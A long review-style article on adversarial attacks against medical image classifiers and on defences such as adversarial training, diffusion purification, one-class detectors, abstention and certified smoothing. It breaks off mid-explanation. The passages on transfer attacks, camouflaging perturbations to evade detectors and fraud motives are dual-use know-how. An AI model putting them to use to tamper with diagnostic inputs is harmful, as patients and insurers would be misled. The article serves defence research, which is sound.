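# Defending Medical AI Against Unseen Adversarial Attacks: Methods, Guarantees and Assurance

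## Medical AI, adversarial attacks and what makes an attack unseen

An adversarial attack on a medical AI model is a deliberate change to its input that causes an error even though the correct answer stays the same. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort X-rays, retinal and skin photographs, or tissue slides into diagnoses, but attackers can also alter billing codes and clinical notes. Developers can prepare a model for the attacks they know about, but an attacker may use a different one. The problem of unseen attacks is how much protection that preparation still gives.

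*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) shows how an adversarial attack can defeat a chest X-ray classifier. The researchers fine-tuned a standard image network on a public collection of X-rays to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and it classified 94.9% of the test images correctly. They then added a faint pattern computed from the network to each image, limiting how much any pixel could change. Accuracy fell to 0%, while the network's average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%. The researchers could not see the changes by eye. Patterns computed on a separately trained copy of the network still reduced accuracy to 15.1%.

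Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) shuffled the pixels of adversarial perturbations before adding them to chest X-rays. They measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC stayed at its normal 0.75 with the shuffled perturbations but fell to between 0.55 and 0.57 with the unshuffled ones.

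### Basic terms

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal definition. For a model f and an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε. The number ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of x that the rules of the attack allow. The definition assumes, without checking, that the budget is small enough to leave the correct diagnosis unchanged.

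The two most common measures of distance are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose a greyscale image has 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-step scale, gives an L∞ distance of about 0.004 and an L2 distance of about 0.88. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. An L∞ limit of 0.004 therefore allows the slight shift across the whole image but not the single-pixel change, while an L2 limit of 1 allows both.

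The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Bortsova and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants any wrong answer, can change only the image and only subtly, cannot send trial images to the target model and does not have its weights. They knew of no earlier medical imaging study that had spelled out its threat model. Their attacker has black-box access, which means having no access to the model's internals. Black-box attackers either query the target model or attack a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope the result transfers to the target. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model and can directly compute which pixel changes raise its error.

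Three search methods appear in nearly every test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the direction that raises the model's error for each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps, moving the image back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that raises the model's score for a wrong answer above its score for the right one.

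Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unattacked inputs, while robust accuracy is its accuracy under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images on which the model stays correct under every allowed perturbation, but testers can only report the share that survived the attacks they ran. Sampling error aside, the reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can lower it.

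Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training. Purification processes an input to remove possible tampering before it reaches the model. Detection flags an input as probably attacked and may lead to abstention, where the system gives no automatic answer and passes the case to a person. Some purifiers and detectors are trained on examples of attacks. A defence is attack-agnostic if it uses no examples of any particular attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer on a given input. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

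### Three senses of "unseen"

An unseen attack is one whose form played no part in building or tuning the defence, but "form" can mean several things. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines an unforeseen attack as any attack that is unknown to the defence's designer and leaves the true label unchanged. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker's perturbation set must strictly contain the one the developer trained for. A new algorithm that chooses perturbations from the set the developer trained for is therefore unforeseen under the first definition but not the second.

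A new search method is the mildest case. If a developer trains against PGD under an L∞ budget and the attacker uses a different algorithm with the same budget, every image the attacker can produce is already in the set that training tried to cover. If PGD came close to finding the worst image in that set, a better search gains little. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model with L∞ adversarial training kept 56.6% accuracy under PGD and 53.0% under a stronger search.

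The gap can be large when the original search was poor. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. A search that followed gradients, as PGD does, left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying 775 combinations of angle and shift on the same model and perturbation set left it at 2.8%.

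An attacker may also keep the same kind of change but exceed the budget. Kang and colleagues took a model with L2 adversarial training and attacked it by warping, which shifts pixels along a smooth field. The model appeared to hold up well at small distortions, but its accuracy collapsed at larger ones, so testing only at one small budget would have made the defence look successful. Distortions can only grow so far, because the correct answer is no longer fixed once a change is large enough to confuse a human reader. Bortsova and colleagues found that an L∞ change of 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, was faintly visible on X-rays but almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue slides.

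New kinds of change, such as rotation, warping or generated texture, are the hardest to defend against. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a small L∞ or L2 distance is sufficient for two images to look alike, but not necessary. Shifting an X-ray sideways by one pixel moves every sharp edge, so some pixels change by a large part of the full range. The shift would not matter to a radiologist, but it puts the image far outside any small L∞ budget, where training under that budget did not constrain the model's answer. The CIFAR-10 results of Rowe and colleagues show the consequence.

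| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD (L∞) | Stronger L∞ search | Rotation and shift | Rotation and shift, then stronger L∞ search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 84.9 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Training on L∞ changes, rotations and both combined | 83.7 | 54.0 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 35.3 |

The L∞-trained model withstood a new search method but did worse against rotation than an undefended model. The effect of L∞ training on accuracy against rotation seems to vary. In Engstrom's experiments, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered it on handwritten digits from 26.0% to 1.2%. All of these accuracies are too low to count as protection. The last row of the table shows that training on rotations repairs much of the damage, but rotation is then no longer an unseen attack.

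Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, altered X-rays with a diffusion model, a generator that here rebuilds an image from a noisy copy, guided by a text prompt. Their attack adjusts only the numerical encoding of the prompt, not the generator or the classifier, until the rebuilt X-ray misleads the classifier. It lowered AUC further than FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner in all six combinations of task and network, and in one multi-disease classifier AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.44. Smoothing or compressing the image first, a simple form of purification, recovered at most 0.02 of AUC.

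A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the single-disease task, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease task. The lower figure weakens the result somewhat, because where the reading changed, the correct answer may have changed too, in which case the image is not an adversarial example. The experiments also do not cleanly test a defence against an unseen attack, because the adversarial training set appears to have included generated images. Adversarial training raised the AUC on generated images to 0.54, compared with 0.60 on PGD images.

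### What is particular to medicine

Hospitals take X-rays in fixed positions and at set exposures. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that this makes attacks easier, because the adversarial pattern doesn't have to withstand the changes in light and angle that would disrupt an attack on a self-driving car. They also thought this consistency made defences specific to medical images a promising line of research.

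Medical training data are scarce because of privacy rules, rare diseases and the cost of collecting images, and the classes are often badly unbalanced. Dong and colleagues link these problems to overfitting and greater vulnerability to attack. They also note that purification, which filters out tampering, can remove a lesion too, because the part of an image that determines the diagnosis may occupy only a few pixels.

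Scarce data also lead many developers of medical models to start from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Bortsova and colleagues tested how this shared starting point affects black-box attacks. On retinal photographs, when the target and surrogate had the same architecture, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 if both started from ImageNet weights, and from 0.86 to 0.44 if both started from random weights. Chest X-rays showed a smaller effect in the same direction. On tissue slides, where pretraining had not improved clean performance, pretrained pairs were harder to attack.

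Private data gave the defender some protection. With a randomly initialised target, training the surrogate on different retinal images raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56, and to 0.75 when the surrogate had only half as many images. But the AUC of a pretrained target that had learned from a small private set still fell from 0.88 to 0.13. These results help interpret the 15.1% from the opening example, where Finlayson and colleagues gave their black-box attacker a surrogate with the target's own architecture and pretraining. That favours the attacker, but it is plausible because so many developers download the same networks.

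Attackers may also have a financial motive. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, starts with American medical billing, where providers already choose codes to get past insurers' software and fraud is a $250 billion industry. If an insurer ran photographs of moles through a melanoma classifier before paying for surgery, a dishonest dermatologist would have a reason to alter the photographs. Rotating them would be a subtler method, since a doctor may hold the camera at any angle. The article raises the same concern about companies whose drug trials depend on an algorithm's reading of scans, and about doctors who might word a record so that a patient in pain gets past an opioid-risk score. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care at the time.

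### Easy to attack, easy to detect?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) claimed that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs, which shaped later work. With white-box access and an L∞ budget of 1/255, PGD reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 93.99% to 0%, whereas attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. They attributed the difference mainly to networks too large for the task, whose error rises steeply when an image changes slightly, and partly to the rich textures of medical images. Bortsova and colleagues found that the claim held much less well under black-box access, where the changes became visible before the attack became highly effective.

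The other claim was that medical attacks are easy to detect. A simple detector using the network's internal features separated attacked from clean images with an AUC above 98%. Trained on FGSM alone, it also detected PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a further iterative attack almost perfectly, and Ma and colleagues wrote that it transferred to "unforeseen attacks". But all four attacks share one L∞ perturbation set, so the detector transferred only to new methods of searching that set, and none of the four was designed to evade it. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested evasion by adding to existing attacks a constraint that hides the altered images from detectors of this type. Ma and colleagues had expected that attacks with less conspicuous features might fool both the model and the detector.

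### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

The X-ray classifier in Ma and colleagues' experiments had a clean accuracy of 93.99% but a clean AUC of only 61%. Both can be true only if one class is far more common than the other, so that a model can be right most of the time while barely distinguishing diseased lungs from healthy ones. Robust accuracy has the same weakness, and it also depends on the attack, the perturbation budget and the kind of change tested.

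An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Accuracy figures support particular steps in that argument. For a pneumothorax classifier that decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, the hospital would have to show who could alter an image between the scanner and the model, which alterations would leave the correct diagnosis unchanged, and how thoroughly testers had searched those alterations for ones that fool the model. It would also have to address alterations that nobody tested. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues observe that a defender must guard against every conceivable present and future attack, while an attacker needs to defeat only one or a few specific defences. Testing cannot cover every possible attack, so part of the argument has to rest on something other than the model's resistance. They suggested storing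 a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, so that investigators can tell whether anyone altered the file later, by whatever method. A fingerprint doesn't help if the tampering happens before capture, for instance with a patch on the lens, so the hospital would have to explain in the assurance case how it guards against that.

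## How training on known attacks is combined with defences that assume no particular attack

Developers can train a model on known attacks and add an attack-agnostic purifier, detector or set of differing models to try to stop unknown attacks. The combination helps less if its parts fail on the same images.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its loss L, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce. Dong and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

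min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E(x, y) is the average over images x with correct labels y, and ‖δ‖∞ is the L∞ size of the change δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the change that raises the loss most within the budget ε. The outer minimum is the developer's task of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Each PGD step computes x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(∇L)). Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π brings the image back within the budget.

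In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) used a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and raising it always increases the loss. Four steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, which is over budget, so Π returns it to 108. Each step changes all the pixels at once in this way. After ten steps, the training code computes the loss on the altered image, still with the correct label, and updates the weights once to reduce that loss. The next batch of images needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

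This takes eleven gradient computations, where ordinary training takes one. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues cut the attack to three steps to save time. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. It fell from 94.8% to 86.8% with L∞ training in CIFAR-10 results reprinted in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024).

### Training on several attacks at once

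If a developer expects both L∞ and L2 changes, average training attacks every image once in each way and reduces the mean of the two losses. Worst-case training reduces only the larger loss. One worst-case method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the two attacks into one. At every step, it tries an L∞ move and an L2 move and keeps whichever raises the loss more.

Average training can hide a weakness because a large gain against one attack makes up for a loss against the other. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

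| Training method, accuracy (%) | No attack | AutoAttack, L∞ | AutoAttack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| Average of L∞ and L2 | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| Worst case of L∞ and L2 (MSD) | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Generalist, L∞ and L2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 |

Compared with L∞ training alone, averaging gained 4.4 points against L2 attacks and lost 4.9 against L∞ attacks. Worst-case training gained about two points against each and lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Generalist, Wang and colleagues' method, did best. It trains one copy of the network per attack, keeps a running average of the copies' weights, and periodically restarts the copies from that average. Wang and colleagues report a "union" score of 55.7% for this model, but that is the mean of its two robust accuracies. The share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks cannot exceed 46.2%.

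Attacks that differ more are harder to combine. StAdv, for example, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. In results that Lin and colleagues reprint, networks trained and tested on a single attack kept 49.0% accuracy against L∞ changes, 47.8% against L2 changes and 53.9% against StAdv. One network trained on all three kept 25.7%, 30.5% and 40.0% respectively. Every extra attack also adds a search to each training step.

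### Diffusion purification

Purification cleans the input without changing the classifier. Some purifiers are denoising networks trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. Lin and colleagues point out that these mostly learn the patterns of the attacks they were trained on, which limits how well they work against unseen ones. An attack-agnostic purifier learns only what clean images look like.

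Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, on which many later purifiers build. It uses a diffusion model that has already learned, from clean images, to remove random noise in many small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image x_a:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is random Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t* rises. DiffPure then runs the diffusion process backwards from t* to zero. At each step it uses the model to estimate the noise in the image, removes a little of it, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The result goes to an ordinary classifier.

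On CIFAR-10, DiffPure typically adds noise for 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps. With a common noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and each pixel gains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change each pixel by at most 0.063 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest adversarial change.

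Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise increases, and eventually match. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the attack, which is the main theoretical reason to expect DiffPure to work on unseen attacks. It doesn't establish how close the distributions are at the noise level a developer can use in practice. A second theorem shows that the distance between the purified image and the original clean one is at most the size of the adversarial change plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is a reason to keep the noise low, but it doesn't prove that purification removes any of the attack.

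The noise level therefore has to be high enough to mask the attack and low enough to keep the content of the image. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the best t* was 0.075 against L∞ attacks, 0.1 against L2 attacks and 0.15 against StAdv, where 1 means pure noise. A developer who doesn't know the attack cannot tune t* to it. Medical images leave even less room for error, because too much noise could erase a small lesion.

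DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks, 70.9% against L2 attacks and 55.0% against StAdv. It used the same setting, 0.125, for all three and had not trained on any of them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *ADBM* that stronger tests have since lowered such figures, in one case from 71.29% to 45.83%.

Part of the protection comes from randomness rather than cleaning. When Nie and colleagues ran the backward process without fresh noise, accuracy under L∞ attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifiers would use, and the purifiers lost most of their robustness. The researchers conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly keep the attacker from finding the most damaging direction, and may be weak at removing a perturbation.

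DiffPure's purification time is proportional to t*, and Nie and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use. Diffusion models are also sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against changes to an image's colours, which are an obvious way to attack skin photographs or stained tissue slides.

### Detectors fitted to clean data

A one-class detector learns from clean images only, unlike the detector that Ma and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. The developer passes a large set of clean images through the classifier, records the activity of one or more internal layers, and computes the average activity and its spread in each direction. The detector scores a new image by how far its activity is from the average, scaled by that spread (the Mahalanobis distance). Another common design uses a network trained to compress and rebuild clean images, and the score is the network's error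 in rebuilding the new image.

The developer then sets a threshold using clean images held back from the fitting. If 99% of them should pass, the threshold is the score that 99% of them fall below. This procedure uses no attacked images, but it fixes the false-alarm rate in advance at about 1%, which matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is attacked and the detector catches 95% of attacks. Among a million images, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacked images and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

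A one-class detector measures how unusual an image is, not whether anyone has tampered with it, so a new scanner or a rare disease can trigger it. An attacker may also evade it with a camouflage attack like the one in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint*.

### Random and diverse ensembles

Randomly changing the input before classifying it, for instance by hiding some patches, can also make a system harder to attack. Attackers respond by averaging their gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, can also yield a certificate.

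An ensemble uses several models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This only helps if an attack that fools one model doesn't fool the others. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, explain that networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same fragile patterns, even when their weights are very different. One attack can therefore mislead every model in an ordinary ensemble into giving the same wrong answer.

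One defence makes the networks in an ensemble learn different features from electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One method adds a penalty to the training loss when the internal features of different networks are linearly correlated. The other splits each recording by frequency and gives each network a different band. Neither method requires attacked examples. The penalty added about 10 minutes to roughly 350 minutes of training per network, and the frequency split added no noticeable time. Adversarial training of the same ensemble would require searching for attacks throughout training.

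### Ways of joining the defences

The simplest combination places a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. If the purifier leaves some of the attack in the input, the classifier has at least been trained on small perturbations. Nie and colleagues found that this combination had higher robust accuracy than DiffPure with an ordinary classifier, under both L∞ and L2 attacks. Lin and colleagues found a similar gain with their own purifier, but clean accuracy fell.

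Purified images look slightly different from the images the classifier was trained on. *PurSAMERE* (2026) addresses this problem by purifying the clean training images and training the classifier on both the original and purified versions. The classifier adapts to the purifier's side effects without being trained on attacked images.

A detector can instead determine how each input is handled. In a hospital, the natural choice is for the model to abstain on flagged inputs and leave them to a radiologist. This takes up the radiologist's time, mostly on false alarms if attacks are rare. The detector can also control the purifier. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a detector to select which sound recordings receive strong purification. Recordings that the detector does not flag avoid the damage from heavy noise, but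 any attack it misses also avoids strong purification.

Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches most closely in AToP, which uses known attacks to train only the purifier. Earlier work had trained the classifier behind a purifier, or both networks together, which they describe as time-consuming.

### AToP: adversarial training of the purifier

AToP passes an image through a random transform t, a purifier g and a classifier f. Lin and colleagues tried three transforms. The first hides a random quarter of the image in small patches. The second adds Gaussian noise before hiding the patches. The third and most drastic makes four noisy copies of the image and hides different patches in each, which together cover the whole image. It keeps only the pixels that the purifier fills in, so no original pixel reaches the classifier directly.

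The best results came from noise plus hidden patches, with a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the purifier. A GAN contains a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The "adversary" in the name is the discriminator, not an attacker. Training starts from a generator that can already fill in missing parts of clean images, and from a finished classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each round goes as follows:

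1. The training code adds an FGSM perturbation to an image x to make an attacked image x′.
2. The transform adds noise to x′ and hides patches of it, and the generator rebuilds the image.
3. The classifier reads the rebuilt image, and the code computes the loss.
4. The code updates the generator's weights to reduce the loss, and leaves the classifier as it was.

The loss for step 4 is

L = L_GAN(x′) + λ · CE(y, f(g(t(x′))))

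The first term rewards rebuilt images that look real and stay close to the original. The second is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, measured against the correct label y. Lin and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1. Without the second term, the generator could produce a convincing image of the wrong class. In medicine, that could be a realistic X-ray of a healthy lung when the patient's lung has collapsed.

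A purifier trained on FGSM might learn to counter little else. To prevent this, the transform destroys most of the attack's pattern before the image reaches the generator. Results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, since the purifier evidently specialised in FGSM when the transform was weaker. When the transform only hid patches, the trained purifier kept 92.0% accuracy under FGSM but 36.7% under 20-step PGD. With added noise, accuracy was 89.8% under FGSM and 84.6% under PGD.

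Lin and colleagues then compared AToP with other defences against three kinds of change, using a different CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Defence, accuracy (%) | No attack | AutoAttack, L∞ (8/255) | AutoAttack, L2 (1) | StAdv (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Training on all three attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 |
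| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| AToP | 89.1 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 56.4 |

AToP was trained with FGSM, an L∞ method, so the L∞ column mainly tests it against a stronger attack of a familiar kind. The L2 and StAdv columns test it against unfamiliar kinds, and there it beat L∞ adversarial training by more than 50 points. Its lead over DiffPure is far less certain, because the gains are 1.2, 2.5 and 1.4 points, and with 512 test images each accuracy has a standard error of about two points.

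AToP's advantage over the same purifier without adversarial training is better supported. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, adversarial training raised accuracy from 59.57% to 72.85% on a larger classifier. In a harder test that combined PGD with EOT to average out the purifier's randomness, it raised accuracy by less, from 63.09% to 68.75% under an L2 budget of 1.

### Diffusion purifiers trained on attacks

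Each AToP update requires running the purifier. Processing 1,000 images and updating the purifier took 62 seconds with the GAN but 144 minutes with a diffusion model. Researchers have since looked for ways to use known attacks in diffusion purification that need less computation.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, left the diffusion model unchanged and trained a second classifier to steer it. This classifier learns to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same image. Training it doesn't require running the whole backward process. During purification, its gradient nudges the image at each backward step towards the class the classifier predicts for the input. The method would have come first in the table above, with 78.1% under L∞ attack, 79.6% under L2 and 59.4% under StAdv.

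Much of that lead disappeared in a stronger test with PGD and EOT. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a larger classifier, the guided purifier kept 64.06% accuracy and DiffPure 46.84%, while three adversarially trained classifiers kept between 64.95% and 66.01%. The guided purifier therefore roughly matched adversarial training on the attack that adversarial training was designed for. The stronger test did not include StAdv, so the 59.4% against StAdv may be too high. Testing one attack on 512 images took about 13.8 hours on four graphics cards, which helps explain why researchers test these defences on so few images.

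Li and colleagues changed the diffusion model itself. A standard diffusion model is trained to estimate the random noise in an image. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) starts from an image that already contains an adversarial perturbation, and is trained to estimate the random noise plus a share of the perturbation. Its backward process therefore leads from the noisy attacked image to the clean one, whereas DiffPure relies on noisy attacked images resembling noisy clean ones. On CIFAR-10, ADBM's robust accuracy was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar clean accuracy.

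Liu and colleagues took a related approach after finding that diffusion purifiers relied on randomness. Their training alternates between searching for a perturbation that fools a classifier and teaching the diffusion model to remove it. They first reshape the perturbation to resemble Gaussian noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove. The method improved robustness across the purifiers and datasets they tested.

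A purifier trained in these ways is no longer attack-agnostic, so, like the older denoisers, it could specialise in the attacks it was trained on. Li and colleagues found that ADBM still did much better than adversarial training on unseen threats. This is encouraging, but they tested it on small everyday photographs, and attacks on those differ from attacks on medical images.

### Adversarial training with abstention

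A system can abstain safely only if it becomes less certain when an attack succeeds. An ordinary classifier may become more certain instead, as Finlayson and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier did. Adversarial training does not reliably fix this. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested six existing methods on CIFAR images as selective classifiers, which answer only when their uncertainty is below a threshold.

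The main measure, AUGRC, is low when the model's errors are also its most uncertain answers. To calculate it, testers accept the model's answers in order of increasing uncertainty, record at each step the share of all images with accepted but wrong answers, and average this share over all steps. Compared with standard adversarial training, a method called IKL-AT raised the average of accuracy on clean and attacked images from 68.05% to 69.90%, but its AUGRC was slightly worse, at 8.00 rather than 7.85. Under attack, three strong methods could answer only 18% to 26% of images at a 5% risk of error.

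Sournac and colleagues proposed evidential adversarial training, in which the network assigns each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all α values.

Suppose a network finds 18 units of evidence for pneumothorax and none against. The parameters are 19 and 1, so the probabilities are 95% and 5%. With only half a unit of evidence for pneumothorax, the parameters are 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The system measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. With a threshold of 0.4, it would answer in the first case and pass the second X-ray to a radiologist.

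During training, PGD looks for the perturbation that shifts the logarithms of the α values furthest, whether or not the answer changes. The loss then has two parts:

L = L_evidence + β · L_alignment

The first part rewards evidence for the correct class on clean images and discourages unsupported evidence. The second penalises the shift between the clean and attacked versions, with weight β. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). Training encourages small shifts but does not guarantee them for every allowed perturbation.

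On CIFAR-10, evidential training reached a mean accuracy of 71.84%, compared with 70.29% for the existing method with the best overall trade-off, and lowered AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52. It also gave the best AUGRC on images with ordinary corruptions. The adversarial tests used L∞ and L2 budgets, so they do not show whether the network would abstain on a warped X-ray or one with generated texture. The same network produces both the answer and the uncertainty estimate, so a perturbation that corrupts one may corrupt the other.

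### When both layers fail

Consider an invented system in which a detector misses 5% of attacked images and the classifier behind it gets 40% of attacked images wrong. An attack succeeds if the detector misses it and the classifier then errs. The probability of this is

P(missed and wrong) = P(missed) × P(wrong, given missed)

Out of 1,000 attacked images, a detector that misses 5% lets through 50, and a classifier with a 40% error rate would get 400 wrong. Both fail on 2% of the images, or 20, only if the classifier errs as often on the images the detector misses as on the rest. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

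| Assumption | Attacks missed | Missed and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| The failures never coincide | 50 | 0 |
| The failures are independent | 50 | 20 |
| Every missed attack also fools the classifier | 50 | 50 |
| The attacker targets both layers | 500 | 300 |

The joint failure rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 5% for the attacks that produced the original figures. It could fall below 2% because larger perturbations may fool the classifier more often but also be easier to detect. If the detector uses the classifier's internal features, the rate could instead move towards 5%, because a perturbation that makes those features resemble those of a normal image of the wrong class both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

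The last row replaces the 5% miss rate with the assumptions that an attacker who knows about the detector gets half of the images past it and that the classifier errs on 60% of those. The detector and classifier then both fail on 30% of the images. The attacker's search is harder because each perturbation has to fool both of them, but the original figures don't limit how often that search succeeds.

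Defences with different names can also share a weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attack images computed on a lightweight substitute purifier with only three denoising steps also defeated other purifiers of the same family, without further tuning for each target. Two such purifiers in a row should therefore not count as two independent layers. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes purification as something that should work independently of any hardening of the classifier, in the sense that a developer can install one without the other. Their errors may still be correlated.

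Developers can measure the joint rate directly by running the same attacked images through both layers and counting those that defeat the whole system. The count is most informative when the attacks target both layers at once, because attacks on the classifier alone would not test the case in the last row of the table.

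## What can be proved about attacks nobody has tried

A certificate covers every change within a stated set, including changes no existing attack can find, but none outside it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of the image fingerprints that software uses to recognise known pictures, describes such a guarantee as holding "regardless of how the perturbation is constructed".

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so *LiST* (2026) uses the two to bracket the true value. The bounds can be far apart. In one test in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a network intrusion detector withstood 91.4% of attacks on records it had classified correctly, but its certified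 accuracy was 59.4%. The researchers had computed the attacks on a substitute model, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

### Randomised smoothing

Most certificates for large image models come from randomised smoothing. The standard proof is by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method starts from any classifier f, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input x, records f's answer, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent answer:

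g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c)

Suppose f outputs "pneumothorax" on noisy copies of an X-ray x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, and an attacker adds a change δ to x. The smoothed classifier's output stays the same if f still outputs "pneumothorax" on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two Gaussian clouds of the same width, with centres ‖δ‖₂ apart. When the centres are close, the clouds largely overlap, so the probability that f outputs "pneumothorax" cannot differ much between them.

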